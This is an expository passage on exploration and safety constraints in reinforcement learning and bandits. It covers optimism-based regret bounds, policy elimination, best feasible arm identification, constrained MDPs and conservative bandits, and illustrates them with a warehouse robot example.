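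Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that R-max comes close to the best average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the polynomial is large. When the maximum reward is 1, their formula for how many visits to each state-action pair are enough includes the term (4NT/ε)³, where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps the best policy needs to approach its average reward, and ε is the permitted error. With ten states, five steps and an error of 0.1, this term is eight billion.

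UCRL2, introduced by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the two labels with confidence intervals. It considers every MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities fit the data, and looks for the policy and MDP that together give the highest average reward. It follows that policy until it has doubled its data on some state-action pair, then plans again.

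The learner can simplify the search by treating the choice of a plausible model as part of the action. At the junction where 10% of left turns led to a crowded aisle, the robot chooses to turn left and also chooses, within the margin, how likely that turn is to lead to the crowded aisle. The planning method, extended value iteration, ranks the possible next states by value and shifts as much probability as the data allow from the worst to the best. If the margin is 0.10 and the crowded aisle slows work down, the optimistic plan assumes that a left turn never leads there. Work on average reward still uses this technique, as in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

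With S states and A actions, Jaksch and colleagues showed that with high probability the regret after T steps is at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A T \ln(T/\delta)}$$

where D is the *diameter*, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, by the quickest route. The diameter matters because an exploring learner may enter a bad region and need up to D steps to get out. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that any method must incur regret of order √(DSAT) on some MDP, which left a gap of √(DS) between the two results. By their calculation, the guarantee for R-max corresponds to regret of order T^(2/3) at best. If the environment changes a few times during the run, a version of UCRL2 that restarts on a schedule has regret of that same order.

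**Bonuses.** Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use the estimated model and add the uncertainty to the reward. Their algorithm, UCBVI, starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards. For each state and action it computes

$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H,\; r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s'|s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') + b(s,a)\Big\}$$

Here r is the reward, the sum is the estimated value of what follows, H is the number of steps in an episode and b is the bonus. In the simple version, b is 7H ln(5SAT/δ)/√N, where N is the number of past visits to the state-action pair. Pairs with no visits get the highest possible value, H. In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest Q, and that Q is the state's value.

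In the previous calculations for an unknown MDP, the bonus had to cover an error in each of the S transition probabilities. Azar and colleagues instead bound the error in a single number, the value of the next state, which reduces the regret's dependence on the number of states from S to √S. Their second version removes another factor of √H by basing the bonus on how much the value of the next state varies. This value can't vary widely at every step of an episode, because the variance of the total reward limits the sum of the variances at the separate steps.

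### The best rates so far

The second version of UCBVI was the first method to match the lower bound for episodic MDPs, but only in long runs. It first needs on the order of S³AH³ episodes, which is 500,000 with ten states (S), four actions (A) and five steps per episode (H). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* by showing that another optimistic method, MVP, achieves the best possible rate for any number of episodes.

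*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) presented the first practical algorithm with the best possible regret rate for average reward. It replaces the diameter with the *span*, written sp, the largest difference the starting state can make to the long-run total reward under the best policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than the diameter.

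| Method | Source | Setting | Regret, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | Jaksch and colleagues | Average reward | DS√(AT) |
| PMEVI | Boone and Zhang | Average reward | √(sp·SAT) |
| UCBVI, second version | Azar and colleagues | Episodes, same probabilities at every step | √(HSAT) in long runs |
| MVP | Zhang and colleagues | Episodes, probabilities may differ by step | √(H²SAT) in runs of any length |

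The last two rates differ because a learner has to estimate H times as many probabilities when those probabilities can change from step to step. Every method except UCRL2 matches the lower bound for its setting.

Recent work has not changed these rates. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents the two versions of UCBVI, the second of which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) proves the first version's bound again. The constant on the main term rises from 20 in 2017 to about 27, while the constant on the secondary term falls from 250 to about 7.

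The guarantees from these rates can be useless for a problem of modest size. In the same small MDP, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the rate for MVP without logarithms gives a regret of about 7,100 after 10,000 episodes, out of a maximum of 50,000. The full theorem multiplies this by a logarithmic factor of about 1,600, so its bound exceeds the maximum and guarantees nothing. The simple UCBVI bonus is as uninformative here as the cautious bonus for harm was. After 10,000 visits to a state-action pair, it is about 7.3, although a whole episode can earn at most 5.

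### What the choice costs to compute

Computing time is rarely the obstacle in small MDPs. UCBVI needs about 2,000 multiplications to plan backwards through five steps with ten states and four actions, and it never lists the million or more policies it chooses from. According to Azar and colleagues, its computation per episode is of the same order as solving an MDP whose probabilities are known. Each sweep of extended value iteration in UCRL2 takes on the order of S²A operations, and the doubling rule limits the learner to planning about 700 times in a million steps.

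Memory grows faster, because a method that stores a model needs on the order of S²AH numbers, which is a billion for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps. *Model-free* methods store only the value estimates, about a million numbers here. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that an optimistic model-free method can also reach the rate √(H²SAT), but only after an initial period whose length grows steeply with H.

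In linear bandits, the hard part is searching over actions. With a list of a thousand actions, the learner computes a thousand indexes, but over a continuous range of actions the index can have many local peaks, and finding the highest may be very slow. *Bandit algorithms for real-time data capture on large social medias* (2018) describes a variant of OFUL, Rarely Switching OFUL, that searches less often because it updates its optimistic weights only a limited number of times, and its regret is of the same order. Learners based on neural networks have no table of visits from which to compute a bonus, so they need other approximations.

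### The case against optimism

The main theoretical objection is that an optimistic learner chooses an action only if that action might be the best. It therefore never runs a test known to be unrewarding, even when the result would resolve the most important uncertainty.

*The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) showed that selecting the policy with the highest upper bound can be arbitrarily far from optimal in a linear bandit with two features and three actions. Their example applies to a robot that can take its usual route, take an alternative route, or drive a test lap that delivers nothing but measures how well its tyres grip.

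| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Alternative route | (1 − ε, 16ε) | 1 − ε |
| Test lap | (0, 1) | 0 |

The true weights are (1, 0), so grip has no effect on reward and the usual route is best by ε. The robot isn't given these weights. The alternative would be better if the weight on grip were above 1/16, so the robot has to estimate that weight closely enough to rule out a value that high. In a run of n rounds with noise of standard deviation 1, this takes about 512 ln n test laps. Each lap loses one unit of reward, so the regret is about 512 ln n, however small ε is.

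An optimistic robot stops long before that. It no longer chooses the test lap once the lap's upper bound is below 1, which happens within about 8 ln n laps with the tightest confidence bounds that Lattimore and Szepesvári derive. It must then get the rest of the information from the alternative route. One trip on that route loses only ε, but it gives just (16ε)² times as much information about grip as a test lap. The robot therefore loses 1/(256ε) times as much as it would with test laps to learn the same amount. This ratio is 39 when ε is 0.0001 and 390 when ε is 0.00001, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks.

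Thompson sampling fails in the same way. After a number of test laps proportional to ln n, the robot's posterior for their reward is so concentrated on low values that a random draw almost never favours another test lap.

Safety checks such as braking tests and inspections seldom earn any reward. A learner that is optimistic about reward won't schedule them, so engineers have to.

The example is weaker than it looks as an argument about efficiency, because the result concerns the limit of very long runs. With ε at 0.0001, a robot that took the wrong route on every one of a million trips would lose only 100 units, while one that ran the ideal number of test laps would lose about 7,000. Running the test laps leads to a smaller total loss only after nearly 100 million trips. Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge that optimism is close to optimal by worst-case regret, as the d√T bound implies,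 but they argue that this standard hides large differences between individual problems.

The disadvantage can appear much sooner in milder versions. If the alternative has features (1 − ε, 2ε) with ε = 0.01, the benefit of the informative action starts to exceed the reward lost by taking it after about 7,000 rounds. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) simulated this version with several values of ε. A standard optimistic method and Thompson sampling both had much higher regret than the paper's own method, LinIMED, whose index compares an action's estimated shortfall in reward with the uncertainty about it.

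One variant of LinIMED did about as well as *information-directed sampling*, the best-known method that weighs the expected loss from an action against the information it gives. A 2021 version of information-directed sampling achieves the best possible long-run regret in linear bandits. So does a method that Lattimore and Szepesvári proposed. It tries a basic set of actions a few times, uses the results to calculate how often to try each action, and falls back on UCB if later data contradict the early estimates. They describe it as "extraordinarily naive" and far from proven in shorter runs.

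For MDPs, the usual alternative is a form of Thompson sampling that draws one plausible model at random before each episode and follows the best policy for it. Azar and colleagues call it a practical competitor to optimism. But in 2017 its guarantees covered only average regret over problems drawn from the learner's prior beliefs, which helps little if those beliefs are wrong. The version with a worst-case guarantee draws several models and uses the most favourable one, so it also depends on optimism.

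## Eliminating policies that the bounds rule out

An optimistic learner can run one policy almost all the time without establishing with confidence that it is the best. To identify the best policy, the learner can also use the lower bounds, discarding a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. In the warehouse, D's upper bound on reward is 0.40, while B and C both have lower bounds of 0.50, so the learner discards D. It keeps A because A's upper bound of 0.55 is still above 0.50.

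The best policy survives this rule whenever all the bounds hold. Its upper bound is at least its true value, which is at least the true value of any other policy, which is at least that policy's lower bound. So no other policy's lower bound can exceed the best policy's upper bound. As Molitor gives it, the same argument shows that if several policies tie for best, they all survive.

The learner applies the rule repeatedly as data arrive, so it needs confidence sequences. A mistake is also more serious than under optimism, because a discarded policy never runs again. If a bound fails once, or the warehouse changes, no later data on that policy will correct the error.

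### What even sampling costs

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour introduced *successive elimination* in 2002. It runs every surviving policy once per round, drops those that the bounds rule out, and stops when one is left.

Suppose the robot starts with no records, considers only reward and uses the margin 2/√n. C has the highest reward. Elimination can discard a policy whose reward is lower than C's by a gap g once the two policies' margins add up to less than g. This takes about 16/g² rounds, which is 100 for D, 400 for A and 1,600 for B. The optimistic rule with the same margin stops running a policy once that policy's margin alone is less than g. This takes about 4/g² trials, which is 25 for D, 100 for A and 400 for B. Elimination loses about 280 shifts of work, four times as much as optimism, because it keeps running policies that already look poor.

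In return, it certifies an answer after about 3,700 episodes. The optimistic robot never certifies one with this margin, because it stops running B when B's upper bound reaches 0.70. C's lower bound stays just under 0.70 however often C runs, so the two intervals always overlap.

Losses from elimination vary over the run. In *SHPRR*, Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026) studied Sequential Halving, a related method that runs all the options equally, keeps the half with the better averages and repeats. They proved that the average shortfall of the survivors shrinks from phase to phase at a controlled rate, so the average loss per trial is highest at the start. Their own method sets a fixed budget for the total loss against a known baseline and allocates more of it to the early phases. In their experiments, it matched or beat the methods they compared it with, including one that divides the budget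 equally.

The robot's losses follow this pattern, but its collisions do the opposite:

| Surviving policies | Work lost per episode | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.175 | 0.09 |
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| B, C | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 |

Each policy the learner discards is safer than the average remaining policy. The argument for using a budget early therefore doesn't apply to a budget of collisions.

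### Eliminating from a million policies

In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees a description of the situation, called the context, before each choice. A policy assigns an action to every context. Unlike in an MDP, the action has no effect on later contexts. With ten contexts and four actions, there are again about a million policies, too many to run one by one.

Dudik, Hsu and colleagues avoid this in *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) by counting each trial towards every policy that would have taken the same action, with the same kind of weighting that Molitor uses for old records. However, actions the learner rarely takes get very large weights. Suppose the robot must turn left or right, and 99 of the 100 surviving policies turn left in almost every context while the other turns right. If the robot picks a survivor at random, it turns right about once in 100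 rounds, so the estimate for the right-turning policy depends on a few records that each count a hundredfold. If it instead picks that policy half the time, the records for both turns get weights of about two.

Their algorithm, PolicyElimination, looks for such a balance in every round:

1. Find a probability distribution over the surviving policies that keeps every survivor's estimate accurate. For each survivor, the average of 1/p over the contexts must be at most 2K, where K is the number of actions and p is the probability that the learner takes the action this survivor would take.
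2. Draw an action from that distribution, after mixing in a small probability μ for every action.
3. Discard any policy whose estimated value is more than 2b below the highest estimate.

The third step is the usual elimination rule with the same margin b for every policy. In round t, with N policies at the start,

$$b_t = 2\sqrt{\frac{2K \ln(4Nt^2/\delta)}{t}}$$

Dudik and colleagues prove that the distribution in the first step always exists by imagining a game in which one player proposes a distribution and an opponent looks for a survivor, or a mixture of survivors, whose estimate would be too noisy. A minimax theorem shows that the order of play doesn't affect the result. If the opponent moves first, the first player can copy the opponent's mixture, and the average of 1/p is then at most K/(1 − Kμ), which is no more than 2K because the algorithm keeps μ at or below 1/(2K). Choosing actions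 uniformly at random would give an average of exactly K, so the learner stays within a factor of two of that while concentrating on actions that survivors favour.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy survives every round, and every surviving policy is within 4b of it. The regret over T rounds is of order √(TK ln(TN/δ)), so having a million policies adds little to it. But the margins for elimination are wide. With four actions, a million policies and δ at 0.01, after 10,000 rounds the learner discards only policies that look at least 0.70 worse than the best, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. After a million rounds, the threshold is 0.08.

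The second step matters for safety because every action keeps a probability of at least μ, even if no surviving policy would take it. In the same example, μ is about 2% after 10,000 rounds and 0.2% after a million. The robot may therefore still perform a dangerous manoeuvre after the learner has discarded every policy that includes it.

PolicyElimination is also impractical to compute. It needs a list of all the policies, the condition in the first step must hold for every surviving policy, and the existence proof gives no method for finding the distribution. It also requires the exact probability of each context. Dudik and colleagues offer a second algorithm, RandomizedUCB, that uses the contexts seen so far instead. It replaces the list with calls to a standard classification program that returns the best policy for any dataset. The number of calls grows only polynomially in the number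 of rounds and log N.

Bibaut, Chambaz and van der Laan (2020), in *Generalized Policy Elimination*, extended the method to infinite families of policies. They measure the size of a family by the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover it. If the logarithm of that number grows no faster than ε^(−p) with p below 1, regret is of order √T apart from logarithms, which is the best possible rate. Their bound is weaker for larger families. Finding the exploration distribution in round t takes on the order of (Kt)² ln t calls to an optimisation program. With two actions (K = 2), that is about 28 million calls in round 1,000, before any constant factor.

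In *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Li, Ratliff and colleagues (2022) later studied how many rounds it takes to certify the best policy on a particular problem, rather than on the hardest possible problem. The number depends on the contexts in which a rival policy disagrees with the best one. For each rival, they divide the noise in the estimated difference between the two policies by the square of the true difference. The rival with the largest ratio determines the number of rounds, and the learner can choose its action probabilities to make that number as small as possible. Li and colleagues proved that no method can succeed in fewer rounds, and gave an algorithm that nearly matches this minimum if it has a large set of past contexts.

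They also proved that a learner can't have both this efficiency and the best worst-case regret. Their example has m contexts and m policies, and each policy departs from the normal action in one context of its own. The first policy is right everywhere. To show that another policy is wrong, the learner has to try that policy's unusual action, which gives no reward. A learner with the best worst-case regret does this too rarely, so it needs on the order of m²/ln m rounds, compared with m ln m for the algorithm of Li and colleagues. With 1,000 policies, that is about 145,000 rounds against 6,900, ignoring constants.

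### Eliminating policies from someone else's data

All of these methods select their own trials, whereas Molitor's method of June 2026 applies the elimination rule to data from an experiment that the analyst doesn't control. The surviving policies form a candidate set, and the analyst can stop once only one is left. Reaching that point takes time proportional to 1/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the next best.

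The option to stop early is useful because planners rarely know Δ. Molitor simulated ten-policy experiments that were planned to be just large enough to identify the best policy 90% of the time at an assumed gap. When the true gap was 25% larger than assumed, only one candidate policy remained after about 80% of the planned sample, on average. When the gap was two to three times larger, this took 20% to 40% of the sample.

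Molitor then reanalysed an experiment by Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, who tested ways to reduce the sharing of misinformation among 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the eight candidate policies assigned a single treatment to everyone.

| Treatment | Users before elimination |
|---|---|
| Video training, AfricaCheck tips | about 1,000 each |
| Emotion suppression | about 4,000 |
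| Deliberation | about 11,000 |
| No treatment (control) | about 13,000 |
| Accuracy nudge, Facebook tips, pledge | never eliminated |

The original study found the accuracy nudge and the Facebook tips most effective. The elimination analysis is consistent with this but can't rule out the pledge, so data from more than 15,000 users were not enough to establish a single best treatment. Two treatments were clearly inferior before a tenth of the data had arrived, so an organiser could have stopped assigning people to them then.

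### How elimination can leave only an unsafe policy

None of these rules considers harm. Suppose the robot has now run each of its four policies 2,500 times, which makes every margin 0.04.

| Policy | Reward interval | Harm interval | Elimination on reward alone | Elimination with a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0 to 0.06 | Discard | Keep |
| B | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.04 to 0.12 | Discard | Keep |
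| C | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.21 to 0.29 | Keep | Discard for harm |
| D | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0 to 0.05 | Discard | Discard for reward |

Comparing rewards alone eliminates every policy except C, because C's lower bound of 0.66 is above B's upper bound of 0.64. But C's entire harm interval is above the limit of 0.10, so C is forbidden. If the warehouse then removes C too, the robot has no policies left.

Even if the robot checks harm alongside reward, it can still discard B, the best safe policy, after comparing it with C. If the robot starts with no data, it can rule out C for harm after 178 episodes of C, well before it would discard B for reward at about 1,600. But if C's collision rate were 0.12 instead of 0.25, ruling it out would take about 10,000 episodes, and the robot would have discarded B long before then.

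A safer method changes the rule itself:

- Discard a policy for harm when its lower bound on harm is above the limit.
- Discard a policy for reward only when its upper bound on reward is below the lower bound of a policy whose upper bound on harm is within the limit.

If the bounds hold, the best safe policy is not eliminated. Its true harm is within the limit, so its lower bound on harm is too. Any policy that could eliminate it on reward is also safe, so that policy's true reward is no higher than the best safe policy's, and its lower bound on reward can't exceed the best safe policy's upper bound.

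After 2,500 episodes of each policy, the learner discards C for harm and D because its reward is low compared with that of A, which is confirmed safe. A and B remain. B's lower bound on reward (0.56) is above A's upper bound (0.54), but B's upper bound on harm is 0.12, so the learner can't yet use B to discard A. B's upper bound on harm falls to the limit of 0.10 only after 10,000 episodes. The extra 7,500 episodes involve about 600 expected collisions, which is within the limit but is a lot of harm just to confirm that B was safe all along. The tighter betting intervals would confirm this in fewer episodes.

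The rule limits which policies remain, but it doesn't limit what happens while the learner samples them. With the robot's original records, the rule discards D immediately but keeps C. The learner needs another 78 episodes to rule out C, and about 20 of them would end in a collision.

### Best feasible arm identification

Researchers call this problem *best feasible arm identification*, where an option is feasible if it respects the limit. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) applies the two-part rule above to problems where performance and each kind of harm are tested separately, as in drug development. With probability at least 1 − δ, its algorithm returns the best feasible option or correctly reports that there is none. As δ approaches zero, the number of tests it uses matches the theoretical minimum, up to constant and logarithmic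 factors.

Because of that minimum, ruling out an unsafe option with low reward takes only as many samples as the easier of the two ways to do it, while the learner must verify both the safety and the reward of the best option. The number of samples each comparison needs is proportional to one over the squared gap. For the four driving policies, the formula assigns about 90% of the total to verifying that B, with its gap of 0.02, is within the safety limit, and less than 2% to ruling out C.

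Cai and Kandasamy compared their algorithm with simpler ones on three simulated problems, each with five options and three limits. The simpler algorithm closest to successive elimination, which runs every test on every surviving option, needed 1.8 to 4.8 times as many tests as theirs. Checking feasibility first needed the fewest tests when every option except the correct one was unsafe but had a higher reward. It needed about three times as many tests as their algorithm when those options were safe but had lower rewards. Some of their algorithm's advantage comes from choosing which test to run. That wouldn't help the robot, because each shift reveals both reward and collisions.

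They also ran simulations based on a trial of secukinumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The 300 mg dose was the most effective, at 54%, but 61% of patients had an adverse event, above the 50% limit. Only the 150 mg dose, which was 47% effective, met both safety limits. A learner that considered effectiveness alone would have certified the 300 mg dose. Even the placebo exceeded the limit on adverse events, at 58%, so an engineer can't assume that the mildest option is safe without data.

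When the number of trials is fixed in advance, the learner may run out before the bounds separate the options. Sequential methods for this case therefore rank options by their averages and drop the lowest. *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2026) gives one whose error probability matches the lower bound up to constants. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to choose among up to 100 prompts for a language model that summarises news articles, with a limit on summary length. The method ranks prompts that seem to meet the limit above all those that don't, and its error probability falls exponentially with the number of trials if a linear model describes the scores. In the two settings where it had the largest advantage, it achieved over 80% and over 90% of the best feasible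 prompt's score, compared with 20% to 50% for uniform sampling. The scoring allowed prompts to miss the limit by 10%. The method always returns a prompt, even if the data are too few to show that it meets the limit, and this weakness would be more serious if the limit were on harm.

A stricter version of the problem requires every trial to be safe. In *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021), a scientist compares several drugs and knows a low safe dose of each. The algorithm gives each surviving drug at the highest dose that the data show to be safe, uses the results to raise that dose, and discards a drug when its greatest possible safe effect is below another's guaranteed safe effect. When effect and harm are proportional to the dose, it finds the best drug without an unsafe trial, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials nearly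 matches a lower bound that includes an extra term for locating the safe dose. However, the guarantee also has a secondary term proportional to 1/γ⁸, where γ is the safety limit, and this factor is a hundred million when γ is 0.10. In *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023) likewise found that requiring safety in every round adds trials, because the learner must start with a phase of forced, cautious exploration.

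Wang and colleagues rely on a dose that the scientist can raise gradually. The warehouse could raise the robot's speed in the same way if slower driving reliably caused fewer collisions. But the robot has four finished policies and no such control, so it can't test a milder form of C before running it in full.

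## Setting a safety limit and counting violations

The warehouse's limit of 0.10 applies to the chance of a collision per episode. A designer could instead apply the same number to each step of an episode, to the damage that actually occurs, or to an average over many episodes. A policy that is forbidden under one version of the limit may be acceptable under another. Theorems about safe learning use all of these versions, sometimes under the same name.

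### What the limit applies to

Most of the theory concerns the *constrained MDP*, an MDP in which a policy's expected total cost per episode must stay within a limit. The warehouse's limit has this form, so it allows a large risk in one situation as long as the robot is rarely in that situation. In the earlier junction example, the policy stays within the limit because the overall chance of a collision was only 0.059, even though people in the crowded aisle face a 0.5 chance of a collision whenever the robot enters.

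A limit on expected cost at every step would forbid this. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study such a limit in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*. The learner may take an action only if its expected cost in the current state is within the limit. In one of their examples, a car at an intersection can either drive slowly and let traffic pass or accelerate hard and merge ahead of it. Collision avoidance rules out the speeds in between, so the car can't get from slow to fast through small, safe increases. A per-step limit can still allow more total cost than a per-episode limit. Over five steps, a limit of 0.10 per step allows an expected total of 0.50, so a designer may need both.

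Expected cost is an average, and the cost that actually occurs can be much higher. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore limit the realised cost C in each round:

$$P(C \le \tau) \ge 1 - \delta$$

This matters when an action changes the spread of outcomes as well as their average, as a higher drug dose can. In their model, the dose multiplies both a patient's expected toxicity and its random variation by a factor g between 0 and 1. Suppose the full dose has an expected toxicity of 1, the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the limit τ is 0.5. A limit on expected toxicity allows g = 0.5, but half the patients would then exceed 0.5. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead require

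$$g\left(c + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau$$

where c is the expected toxicity at full dose and κ is the scale of the noise. With δ at 0.05, g can be at most about 0.225. The chance of exceeding the limit is then about 0.7%, well below 5%, because the formula has to cover every noise distribution with tails no heavier than a bell curve's. In their experiments, this approach led to substantially fewer violations than limits on expected cost.

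A limit on realised cost ignores how far an outcome exceeds it. Suppose a policy causes $1 million of damage in one episode out of 200 and none in the rest. It meets a limit of $100 with δ at 0.01, although its expected cost is $5,000 per episode. For the robot, whose cost is either 0 or 1, the two kinds of limit are equivalent, because a 90% chance of no collision is an expected cost of 0.10. The warehouse would have to choose between them only if it measured damage instead of counting collisions.

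### Offsetting unsafe episodes with safe ones

A policy's *violation* is the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit, which is 0.15 for policy C. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define two ways to total violations over K episodes:

$$\text{signed} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(c_k - \alpha), \qquad \text{positive} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\; c_k - \alpha)$$

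Here c_k is the expected cost of the policy in episode k, and α is the limit. Safe episodes offset unsafe ones in the signed sum, but every safe episode counts as zero in the positive sum.

Suppose the robot alternates for 100 episodes between a policy with harm 0.00 and one with harm 0.20. The signed total is 50 × (−0.10) + 50 × 0.10 = 0, and the positive total is 50 × 0.10 = 5.0.

The expected number of collisions is 10, the same as for a policy exactly at the limit. If only the warehouse's annual repair bill matters, the signed sum is the right measure. But if different people work on alternate shifts, half of them face twice the permitted risk, and the others' safety doesn't offset that. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash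 by driving too cautiously afterwards.

A bound on the positive sum also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that if the positive sum is at most V, then at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. If V is √K, at most 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes (10%) can exceed the limit by 0.10 or more, and at most 10,000 of the first million (1%). A bound on the signed sum alone would allow half of all episodes to be unsafe, no matter how many are run.

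### Why a price on harm leads to oscillation

In *Lagrangian* methods, the learner looks for the policy with the highest reward minus a weight times the cost. It raises the weight when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. These methods are popular because, at any fixed weight, the learner faces an unconstrained MDP. But Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum of violations for these methods. For slower methods, which solve a linear program before each episode, they proved that the positive sum grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors.

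The warehouse example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the robot already knows every policy's true reward and harm. C scores highest while the penalty weight on harm is below about 0.59, and B scores highest just above that. Each episode of C raises the weight in proportion to 0.15, and each episode of B lowers it in proportion to 0.02. The weight therefore hovers around 0.59, and the robot runs C in two of every 17 episodes, indefinitely. Changing the weight in smaller steps doesn't alter this proportion. The signed total stays near zero, while the positive total reaches about 176 after 10,000 episodes.

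More data wouldn't help, because this robot has nothing left to learn. The method finds the best mixture of policies, which runs C in two episodes out of 17 and B in the rest. This gives an average harm of exactly 0.10 and an average reward of 0.612, compared with 0.60 for B alone. But the method never settles on a single policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that guarantees for such methods usually apply to a policy picked at random from all those used during learning. The limit then holds on average over the picks, but any one policy may violate it badly.

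*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) bounded the sum of positive violations for a Lagrangian method that required heavy computation. Müller and colleagues then dampened the oscillation in a method that needs less computation by rewarding randomness in the policy and penalising large Lagrange multipliers. In their simulations, with five states, five actions and five steps, the standard method kept violating the limit while theirs settled on a safe policy. Their proven bound is much weaker than these results, since it grows as K^0.93 over K episodes. Ignoring constants, the bound on the robot's average violation per episode falls to 0.10 only after about 190 trillion episodes.

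Stradi and colleagues reduced the growth to √K later that year with a penalty weight that is zero when an optimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit, and a fixed high value otherwise. To set the high value, the designer has to know the largest *safety margin* (how far expected cost is below the limit) that any policy can achieve. In October 2026, Yu, Wei and Lee removed this requirement in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*. Their method also works when rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as they depend linearly on known features and the learner sees them in full after each episode.

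### What happens in the remaining δ

The strictest guarantees keep every episode within the limit with probability 1 − δ, and this probability usually covers the whole run. Every episode is safe if all the confidence intervals hold, but if one fails, the theorem guarantees nothing for the rest of the run. The robot might then wrongly classify C as safe and keep running it. With δ at 0.01, this possibility adds at most 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.15 = 15 expected collisions over 10,000 episodes. If a company has 1,000 such warehouses, the guarantee could fail in about ten of them.

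Designers can choose a much smaller δ, because reducing an interval's failure chance from 0.01 to one in a million widens it by only about 65% under Hoeffding's formula. But δ covers only the risk of unrepresentative samples, not drift or a wrong model, so someone still has to watch the collision count.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's guarantee for realised cost, δ instead applies to each round separately, and a second probability covers errors in the estimates. With δ at 0.05 and 1,000 patients, the guarantee can hold even if 50 patients exceed the toxicity limit.

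### Limits relative to current performance

Sometimes nobody can name an acceptable level of loss, but people can say how much worse than the present they would tolerate. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If μ₀ is the expected reward of the *baseline* (the current version) and μ_s is that of the option in round s, the requirement is

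$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_s \ge (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

Each round in which the learner uses the baseline adds αμ₀ to a surplus that it can use for exploration. If A is the robot's baseline and α is 0.10, each shift of A adds 0.05. Trying a policy that might complete no work at all uses up 0.45, so it takes nine shifts of A to build up enough surplus for one trial.

The simplest strategy is to run the baseline until the surplus covers the worst possible loss from all later exploration. This multiplies the regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 for the robot. Wu and colleagues propose Conservative UCB, which picks the option with the highest upper bound, then uses lower bounds to check that the total would stay high enough. If it wouldn't, the algorithm runs the baseline. This adds a term to the regret bound instead of multiplying it. They also prove that some added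 regret is unavoidable, even for a learner that has to meet the requirement only at the end. So in the worst case, meeting the requirement throughout adds no more regret than meeting it only at the end. But Efroni and colleagues report that conservative methods perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious.

The requirement above applies to expected reward, so bad luck could still push actual revenue below 90%, which matters to a company that needs the cash. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the limit to the reward actually received. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the baseline is harder to describe in an MDP, because its total reward by a given time may differ greatly from its long-run average multiplied by that time. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that even a long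 record of the baseline may provide little information about other actions.

A more serious objection is that a large surplus can offset a very bad round. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 for a shift without a collision and 0 otherwise. A earns 0.98 on average, so with α at 0.10 the required average is 0.882. The robot could meet that requirement while running C, which earns 0.75, in 42% of its shifts. In a clinical trial, good results for earlier patients would offset a harmful treatment given to the next one.

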